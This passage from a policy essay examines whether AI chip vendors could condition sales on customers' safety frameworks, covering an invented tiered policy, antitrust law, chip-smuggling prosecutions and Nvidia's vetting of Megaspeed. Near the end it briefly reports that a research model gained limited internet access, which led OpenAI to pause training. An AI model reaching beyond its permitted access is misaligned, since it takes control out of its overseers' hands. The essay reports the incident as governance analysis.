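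In the second example, the US approved chip exports to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi AI company, on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies. The statement does not describe the requirements or mention the safety of any models the companies might train. The Middle East Institute's January policy paper, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), called for a clear roadmap for such exports.

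G42 announced that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that a spokesperson had earlier said the company's security frameworks gave assurance "against diversion or misuse". "Misuse" might include unsafe AI, but in a negotiation about export licenses it more likely means use by forbidden parties.

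Eight months later the terms changed to let two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without a license, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the companies as G42 and its affiliate Core42. To keep this treatment beyond April 6, 2027, they must either become American companies or apply again. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. A safety condition would also be less dependable than it looks if a government could negotiate it away for diplomatic reasons.

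### An illustrative policy for 100,000 accelerators

The Diffusion Rule shows that the government of a seller's country can set a threshold, demand evidence, send in an outside assessor and punish a breach. Vendors could use the same structure for safety. The policy below is invented, and a real one would need more detail. It follows developers' responsible scaling policies in fixing safeguards in advance for each level of danger, but it sets the levels by the customer's compute instead of the model's abilities.

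Suppose a developer orders 100,000 accelerators as fast as the H200, or about 1.58 billion TPP in total. The vendor adds the new order to the chips the customer and its affiliates already own, because otherwise anyone could avoid the policy by placing small orders.

| Customer's total compute | Roughly, in H200s | What the vendor requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 million TPP | Below 32,000 | Only what export law requires |
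| 500 million to 1.5 billion TPP | 32,000 to 95,000 | A published safety framework that covers the models the customer will train |
| Above 1.5 billion TPP | Above 95,000 | The framework, plus an outside check before the first delivery and every year afterwards |

The first line is set at roughly the computing power a customer needs to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, within three months. The vendor would have to review both lines regularly. A customer that trains no large models, such as a weather service, could say so in writing and skip the other requirements.

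As evidence, the customer would submit its safety framework, the name of someone who can stop a training run, a summary of the tests on its latest model, and a list of serious incidents with what it changed after each. The vendor would check only that the framework lists dangerous abilities, describes tests for them, and states what happens if a model fails, without grading the framework's quality. Large developers could submit the framework they already publish under SB 53.

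The outside evaluator would check only whether the developer keeps the commitments in its framework. It would need access to the developer's records, but the vendor would receive just the conclusion. The Diffusion Rule's assessors had an easier job because they worked from a federal catalog of security controls.

Breach would mean a false statement in the evidence, a training run or release that violates the framework, a refusal to admit the evaluator, or a failure to report a serious incident. An incident would not itself be a breach, because that would give customers a reason to hide accidents. A customer would have 30 days to fix a breach. American sales law has a similar rule. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller with reasonable grounds to doubt that a buyer will perform a contract can send a written demand for assurances and suspend deliveries until it receives them. A buyer that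 does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, has repudiated the contract. A chip vendor could use this rule to enforce safety commitments only if they were terms of the contract.

Next come the levers. Suppose the vendor ships the order in four equal lots and stops when it discovers a breach. At 40% utilization, the developer could still reach 10^26 operations with what it has:

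| Lots delivered | Accelerators | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 116 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 58 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 39 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 29 |

Withholding later lots of chips slows the developer but doesn't stop it, and once the last lot is delivered, the vendor has nothing left in the order to withhold. The check before the first lot therefore matters more than any later check.

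After delivery, a vendor's strongest way to influence a customer is to withhold future chips, at least if the customer is a developer that needs a new generation every year or two. The next strongest is to withhold support, because large clusters break down constantly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, and problems with the GPUs and their memory were the largest cause. If a vendor stopped sending engineers and spare parts, a cluster would gradually become less useful, but the vendor's contract would have to allow this.

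Software updates are the most awkward means of enforcing safety commitments. Withholding new features is only a mild penalty, because a developer can usually keep training on the old version. Withholding security fixes would be a harsher penalty, but it would leave known vulnerabilities in a cluster that may hold a dangerous model's weights, and the public would bear part of that risk. A sensible policy would promise security fixes to all customers, including those in breach.

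### Three difficult customers

Suppose a laboratory receives all 100,000 accelerators it ordered and, six months later, deletes a promise to pause from its safety framework. The vendor first has to decide whether the change weakens the framework. Developers rewrite these policies often, sometimes because a test has turned out to be useless. Some frameworks also allow a developer to relax its safeguards without violating the framework. OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

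If a customer revises its safety framework after buying chips, the vendor could hold it to the version in force when it signed, until its next order, and have an evaluator compare the two versions. But the vendor could enforce this only by withholding support or refusing the next order. Holding developers to their frameworks also gives them a reason to publish vague ones, since a vague promise is hard to break. Requiring frameworks to include certain content helps, but the stricter the requirement, the more the vendor is writing its customers' safety policies.

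The second customer is a cloud provider that buys the chips to rent to thousands of tenants. It trains no models itself, so its own framework would be irrelevant. The vendor would instead require it to apply the same terms to tenants above the threshold. This would take less work than the number of tenants suggests, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has room for only three tenants with 32,000 each at any one time.

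The harder case is a tenant that stays below the threshold by renting 20,000 accelerators from each of two providers. The vendor might notice if both providers gave it their customer lists, as Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds to do. If a provider refuses to drop a careless tenant, cutting off the provider's supply would also hurt all its other tenants. A better remedy would be to reduce the provider's next allocation by the amount the careless tenant uses.

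An open-weight developer, the third customer, publishes its finished models so that anyone can download and modify them. Many safety commitments assume that the developer keeps control of its models and can, for example, block dangerous requests or withdraw a model after an incident. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. If the vendor required its customers to be able to withdraw their models, it would exclude every open-weight developer, including Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models.

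The condition would instead have to apply before the model is published. The developer could test the model for dangerous abilities, test it again after trying to remove its safeguards as an attacker would, and publish the results before releasing it. This seems workable, and stricter testing is easy to justify because the release can't be undone. But the condition wouldn't cover people who modify the model afterwards. Adapting a published model takes far less compute than training one, so someone who adapted it for harm on a hundred rented chips would fall far below the threshold.

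### Antitrust law and refusals to sell

In the United States, a vendor may usually refuse to sell to lawful customers. *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) concerned a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who sold below its suggested prices. The Supreme Court held that a private manufacturer may choose whom it deals with and may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell. A safety condition fits that description well. If the buyer also signs a contract accepting the condition, courts can review the contract, but they generally ask whether such terms between a seller and its buyer harm competition on balance, and a promise to test models does not obviously do so.

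The *Colgate* right to choose customers applies only when the seller has no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly, a limit that matters for Nvidia. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station, and the Court treated the refusal as an attempt to monopolize. Nvidia would face a similar problem if its safety reviews repeatedly went against customers that also bought AMD's chips, or developers whose models competed with Nemotron. Later decisions are friendlier to dominant sellers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said its broadest ruling against a company for ending cooperation with a rival was at or near the outer limit of liability. A vendor that published its criteria and applied them to everyone, including companies it had invested in, would probably avoid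 antitrust liability.

An agreement between vendors carries much more antitrust risk than a decision by one vendor. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They argued that copying was wrong, but the Court said this would not justify the boycott even if true. The closest parallel is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied its product a seal of approval after tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. If Nvidia and AMD agreed to supply only developers with a certain safety certificate, a developer they refused could make nearly the same complaint.

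A safety motive is a poor defense in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition led to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court later declined to condemn all joint refusals to deal automatically, reserving that treatment mainly for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. The leading chip vendors fit that description fairly well.

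White House support would not solve the antitrust problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

Each vendor could lawfully adopt its own policy or decide for itself to rely on a standard written by an independent body. Vendors could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. They may also lobby together for a law, because the Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since the *Noerr* case of 1961. This favors Suleyman's version, since vendors that all refuse the same customer because a statute requires it are not conspiring.

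### Competence, favoritism and power

The outside evaluator in the illustrative policy only partly makes up for the vendor's lack of expertise. Someone still has to choose the evaluators and decide what happens if an evaluator can't tell whether a developer is meeting its safety commitments. Shipping anyway would reward developers for being hard to check, but refusing would deny chips to careful developers whose unusual methods are hard to evaluate.

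A vendor with such doubts could add precautions without waiting to resolve them, as Anthropic did when it had doubts about Claude Opus 4. It could make the first lot smaller and repeat the check before the second. This is a reasonable compromise, but a developer racing a competitor would see the smaller lot as a penalty for something nobody had shown it did.

The worry about favoritism has a concrete basis. If Nvidia had adopted Suleyman's condition in 2023, it would have been judging both Inflection, which it partly owned, and Inflection's competitors. Published criteria and an independent evaluator would make it hard for a vendor to abuse open refusals, and the vendor could also let refused customers appeal to an arbitrator. Delays are harder to police, because a vendor can give a customer it dislikes a later delivery date without mentioning safety, and customers rarely know their place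 in the queue. Supporters of conditional sales could also ask for an auditor to check the order of deliveries, but vendors would resist because they treat that information as a commercial secret.

A vendor that can refuse customers over safety could also refuse them for other reasons. It might start by requiring tests for biological weapons risks and later add conditions about copyright, politics or which company's networking equipment the customer uses. The vendor could guard against this by listing the permitted conditions in its contracts and ending each condition once a law covers the same ground.

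Contracts help less if the pressure comes from a government. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. An official who disliked a developer's public statements, or its model's answers, could press a chip vendor to stop selling to the developer, and a safety clause would give the vendor a respectable reason to comply. The developer could sue, but it would have to show that the official had coerced the vendor, and wait for its chips in the meantime.

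## What chip smuggling shows about vendors' knowledge of their customers

Vetting customers, keeping records and setting conditions on sales all require a vendor to know something about its buyers. The smuggling of AI chips to China is the best available test of how much vendors know. Finding out who has the chips should be easier than finding out how safely the holders operate, and vendors have had strong reasons to try, because a seller that knowingly helps to evade export controls risks prosecution.

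### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every estimate extrapolates from deals that somebody noticed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on press reports about resellers and their shipments, and had to allow for deals that no reporter had found. Huang has said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of Nvidia's leading chips that year, so the middle estimate is about a tenth of that.

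In July 2025 the Financial Times tried to set a minimum. Its reporters examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's processors had reached China in three months. If a server with eight accelerators costs about $400,000, which is a rough figure, then

($1,000,000,000 ÷ $400,000) × 8 = 20,000 accelerators

At that rate, smugglers would move 80,000 a year, which is well within Grunewald and Fist's range.

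Prosecutors have found less smuggling than the estimates suggest, as one would expect. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors under the Trump administration. Two or three billion dollars would buy 40,000 to 60,000 accelerators over nearly two years. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the larger estimates are too high, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

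### Three prosecutions

The buyer in a federal case in Tampa resembles the bakery that orders lasers in BIS's customer guidance. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor bought graphics processors bound for China although it had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The Justice Department announced the charges in November 2025, alleging that the defendants had exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and had tried to send newer ones. Any seller that looked up the company might have wondered why an estate agent needed such chips.

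In Houston, the owner of Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said in December 2025 that he and his company had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist. By then Nvidia could no longer see what happened to the chips, and a check at the original sale would have worked only if the seller had recognized that the buyer's stated purpose was false.

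The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, the American server maker. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China. That would be around 50,000 accelerators at the price assumed above. They allege that servers worth at least $510 million reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, but don't claim in the indictment that all of the servers did.

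This case is the most useful one for judging vendors because inspectors did check the servers. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real machines were already in China and the inspectors saw non-working dummies. According to the indictment, one auditor was away from the site, staying with a buyer. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

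Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on November 12, 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, a former manager of the company's Taiwan business, is still at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. If the allegations against Liaw are true, Nvidia was relying on a server maker whose co-founder was helping the smugglers, and Supermicro would have given reassuring answers to a questionnaire.

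Checks that don't depend on the buyer's honesty can be more reliable. A dummy server can't answer a message that only a genuine chip can sign, and a smuggler can't use a hair dryer to move a secret key from one chip to another. Investigators can trace individual machines. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers, all with Nvidia's B300 chips, had entered China. But they did this after the fact and had the power to seize records, which vendors don't have.

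### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed is a neocloud headquartered in Singapore. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg (2026).

Reports of how much Megaspeed bought vary widely. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath Online, which cites Bloomberg. More than half were from the Blackwell series, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed bought up to $2 billion of older chips from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia. The US had earlier sanctioned Inspur for supplying supercomputing hardware to China's military.

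The third figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes it as the value of contracts for Nvidia hardware that export controls keep out of China. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) says the total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, some of them for computing capacity through 2028. The total is therefore a better measure of Megaspeed's plans than of the number of chips it received, for which the customs data are the best guide. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (2026) reports that the records include $3.6 billion of deposits from a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and an $804 million order from a supplier linked to Inspur.

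Renting chips to Alibaba was legal as long as the chips stayed outside China, because the licensing rule for remote access took effect only in November 2026. Megaspeed's Chinese customers therefore did not prove wrongdoing. But they gave the company an obvious reason to buy chips that they could not buy themselves, and an unscrupulous company would have had buyers for diverted chips among its existing customers.

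### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia did look. Its staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, where they reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell processors, and passed details of the inventory to American officials. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, there should have been at least 68,000. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, running them would take

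68,000 × 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 100 megawatts

which is ten times the size of data center that BIS says deserves extra scrutiny. A site that large is hard to overlook. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed the same mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed.

The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Nvidia's teams may not have visited every site, and neoclouds often receive chips before their buildings are ready. But most of the Blackwells had reportedly arrived more than six months earlier, which weakens the second explanation.

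The official investigation began before Nvidia's first known action. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

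Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a later date. He testified on December 2, 2026 that in October 2025 he directed the company to block sales to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The four-month difference may have a simple explanation, such as a first block that didn't cover every subsidiary, but the summary doesn't include one. The committee's Republican majority, which is pressing for tighter export controls, wrote the summary.

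Two more of Teter's reported answers bear on how seriously Nvidia took its checks. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. That is reasonable if somebody then looks for them, since 50 chips out of tens of thousands could easily be a clerical error. He also indicated that when Nvidia blocked companies in the network of Megaspeed's founder in November, it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. This is harder to defend, because Megaspeed had bought much of its hardware through a server maker, and a block on Nvidia's own sales alone would have left that route open.

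### What investigators allege and what is unproven

Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China or helping others to do so. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department has added seven Southeast Asian companies to its blacklist, including three with Megaspeed in their names, according to Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. Megaspeed denies the allegations. The departments' joint statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", and Commerce can blacklist a company without proof in court.

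The most direct evidence so far is a Bloomberg report from late November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell processors in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. If so, restricted chips reached China, but the report doesn't establish that they were among the chips Megaspeed had imported. The Supermicro case suggests that smugglers had other sources.

### Huang's testimony

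Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest in the matter because of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned over it in mid-November 2026, but the board reinstated him after President Trump intervened.

On December 1 Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company, or why it had stopped the sales. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for customer due diligence. In 2025 he had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview he acknowledged having seen reports of smuggling and said he did not deny that it happened.

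Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, in his written statement, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that recent reports had raised further questions and that he wanted to get to the bottom of them. Hanson compared this with Huang's prepared statement for the House, which said Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". The earlier version was about what Megaspeed did. The later one is about what Huang believed at the time, so it would still be true if a court found that Megaspeed was a smuggling operation. Huang also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, but kept his stated belief that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

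If Nvidia's defense rests on what it believed, then how it formed those beliefs matters. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two House committees, accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). By their count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. These counts are weak evidence of willful blindness, since they depend on how often they asked him about things a chief executive wouldn't handle. Stronger evidence is that he couldn't describe the checks on Nvidia's largest customer in the region, a year and a half after federal investigators had asked for the sales records.

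Export law can treat a seller that deliberately avoids facts as if it knew them. *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) argues that the law already required Nvidia to question its buyers, verify their answers and refuse suspicious deals. The paper is right that Nvidia could not sell to anyone and ignore warning signs, but it goes too far if it means that the law required Nvidia to know where every chip ended up. A seller that properly investigates a red flag and believes a convincing lie has generally not broken the rule.

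The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* lists two similar recent settlements, one of $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and one of $36 million with Bosch, the German engineering company. Applied Materials had shipped its machines through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company, and Bosch had supplied Huawei and its affiliates. Neither case involved a buyer secretly passing the goods to somebody else.

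Nvidia can also argue that the government did not share its suspicions. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, when Megaspeed was not on a blacklist and Commerce had sent no letter requiring a license for sales to it. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that members of both parties now want to know what Commerce told Nvidia and when. The criticism of Commerce seems fair, because the department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. But this is a weaker defense for Nvidia after May 2025, when a request for one customer's sales records should itself have been a warning.

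On December 6, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no evidence that Nvidia had broken the law and called it a "good corporate citizen", according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). He said investigators are looking at other companies and individuals, but that people at Nvidia could face charges if new evidence emerges (EconoTimes, *Blanche Says Nvidia Employees Could Face Charges if New Evidence Emerges*). He also said he had no information showing that Huang had committed a crime.

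Blanche has seen evidence that the public hasn't, so his statement deserves some weight, but he also serves the president who had just helped Huang get his job back. Even if he is right, Nvidia could have committed no crime and still have checked its customers poorly. A prosecutor needs to show that somebody at Nvidia knew or deliberately avoided knowing, while a critic who wants vendors to vet their customers needs to show only that the vendors could have found out.

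### Nvidia's new measures

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls. On November 30 the company required foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. Huang told senators that the security chief will now report directly to him.

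Fleet Intelligence would probably have exposed the puzzle at Megaspeed sooner. If Megaspeed had to show 68,000 Blackwells online and could show only a few thousand, Nvidia would have had a list of missing serial numbers, not just an impression from a site visit. Somebody would still have had to stop the next shipment. The new posts matter because a compliance chief who answers to the board as well as to Huang can raise doubts about a big customer without going through the people who profit from the sale.

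The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not have caught an estate agent in Florida, and it excludes neoclouds in the United States. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that are American on paper but controlled by Chinese entities, and promotes some of them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. The location check would not flag such a company, because its chips would be where they should be.

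### Sales that the government approved

Many of the chips that worry Congress did not have to be smuggled. Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's finding that Nvidia, with the Commerce Department's approval, had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies "linked to the Chinese military". Kenyon gives a similar number, nearly 900,000, but describes it as approvals for Chinese companies to buy chips from both Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. A license does not prove that any chips were delivered, so the number now in China under these licenses may well be lower. The committee's phrase "linked to the Chinese military" can also cover large commercial companies.

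Even with these doubts, the 879,000 figure is about six times Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for smuggling in 2024. Diversion means the vendor had wrong information about its customer, but in these sales Nvidia knew the buyers' names, listed them on license applications, and had the government's consent. Anyone who thinks the sales were a mistake is objecting to policy. Adding the 879,000 to the smuggled chips, as speakers angry at Nvidia tend to do, makes its vetting look worse than the evidence shows.

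However, Nvidia took an active part in discussions of the sale conditions. According to the committee's account of Teter's interview, a senior Commerce official sent him draft security conditions for sales of H200 chips to China in early 2026. Teter showed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several government agencies. Asking buyers whether they can meet a condition is a normal part of writing rules, but it is less normal for the seller to speak for them. Teter also confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to route H200 sales through two companies that press reports describe as possible smuggling fronts. He questioned whether preventing diversion *within* China mattered, though the January 2026 rule requires the vendor to describe how the recipient will keep forbidden users out.

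### What Nvidia could have found out

Most of the warning signs at Megaspeed were within Nvidia's reach, and each had an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Where Nvidia could have found it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No history before 2023 | Singapore's company register | Most neoclouds are new |
| Past Chinese state investment in connected companies | Corporate records | Old investments don't prove present control |
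| Large deposits from an Alibaba unit | Megaspeed's contracts, if Nvidia asked for them | Renting chips to Chinese companies abroad was legal |
| Far more chips imported than visible | Customs data and Nvidia's own visits | Unfinished buildings, or sites nobody visited |

Journalists found the second sign without any power to demand documents. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to earlier Chinese state investment. A vendor about to ship billions of dollars of restricted hardware could have paid for the same search. Unlike the journalists, it could also have withheld the next shipment until Megaspeed explained itself.

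How much Nvidia chose not to ask is less certain. An approval within four days leaves little time to trace owners, and the reported silence toward server makers looks like neglect. But Nvidia may have asked good questions later and received false answers. Huang's testimony doesn't settle this, because he couldn't recall what the company did. Nvidia could answer much of the criticism by publishing a dated account of its checks on Megaspeed, including the questions it asked and the replies it got, although its lawyers would presumably object during a criminal investigation.

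### From identity to safety

Even the hardest questions in these cases have definite answers, such as who owns Megaspeed and which building each chip is in. Investigators who disagree about where the chips are can inspect the building and count them. A vendor that asks whether a developer tests its models adequately has nothing comparable to count, and the developer may sincerely believe that it has done enough.

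The answers also go out of date faster. A company's ownership may stay the same for years, and moving a rack of servers takes a truck, but a developer can drop a safety test in an afternoon because a competitor has announced a release date, and no shipping record would show it. During his House interview, Huang repeatedly deferred to the government on military uses of his chips. According to the chairmen's summary, he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train models on Blackwells. If Nvidia's chief executive doesn't know whether his company is helping with a forbidden use, he is unlikely to know which of his lawful customers cut short an evaluation.

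Safety is easier for a vendor to check than smuggling in two respects. The developers that matter most are few and famous, so a vendor doesn't have to trace them through shell companies, and several have published their own safety policies and incident reports. They also have less reason to lie than a smuggler, who would have no business if the truth came out. A vendor can therefore learn whether a large customer has a safety policy or has admitted to a serious incident more easily than Nvidia could have learned who was behind Megaspeed. To learn whether the customer follows its policy, the vendor would need somebody inside the laboratory. Even that might not be enough, since the inspectors who counted 2,107 servers for Supermicro were inside the building.

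## How vendors' incentives compare with those of model developers

Even if a vendor could learn more about its customers, it would still need a reason to try. Model developers had several reasons to publish safety commitments, but most of them apply only weakly to chip vendors.

### Why developers made promises

Developers encounter the hazard first. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons, its own employees read the results and had to decide what to do next. An engineer at a chip vendor sees memory errors and overheating, which look the same whether or not the model in training is dangerous.

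Some researchers at model developers joined because they worried about AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Such researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so managers have to take their opinions seriously. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays the criticism that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. No similar campaign by a chip vendor's staff has come to light.

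Competition explains part of that request. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, but if all developers slow down together, each roughly keeps its place. So a developer that fears the technology can want a collective slowdown even while it races. A chip vendor sells to all the competitors and profits from the race whoever is ahead, so a collective slowdown would reduce its sales to all of them.

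Governments also asked developers for promises and mostly left vendors alone. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to publish their safety policies. It did not ask Nvidia, so Nvidia had no need to explain why it hadn't published one.

Customers give developers another reason to publish safety policies. A bank that lets an AI agent read its records wants some assurance that the agent will behave, and having a policy helps the developer close the sale. The bank is unlikely to ask about the chip vendor's position on testing.

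Finally, the law now requires much of what developers began doing voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models to which California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply, including some that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers that already had a safety framework when SB 53 passed had less work to do than those without one, and had probably influenced legislators' views of what a framework should contain. Chip vendors had no such law to prepare for.

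### What the promises cost in 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

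Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during it. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can cost Anthropic a good deal commercially while hardly changing when dangerous models arrive.

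OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This was its second interruption in two months. It had earlier paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (Kahn, Fortune's AI newsletter, 2026). OpenAI is also paying for more monitoring, which increases the computing needed during development by 20% (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

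OpenAI's pauses followed failures, so they are better evidence that it reacts to incidents than that it prevents them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism when Anthropic announced earlier changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions by individual companies.

Developers have also weakened their promises:

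- Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing training if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of danger. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, and now promises a delay only under narrower conditions, which include being ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.
- In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that its framework tracks, in the same revision that let it relax safeguards if a competitor did.
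- xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished one within three months. It missed the deadline and published the framework that August.

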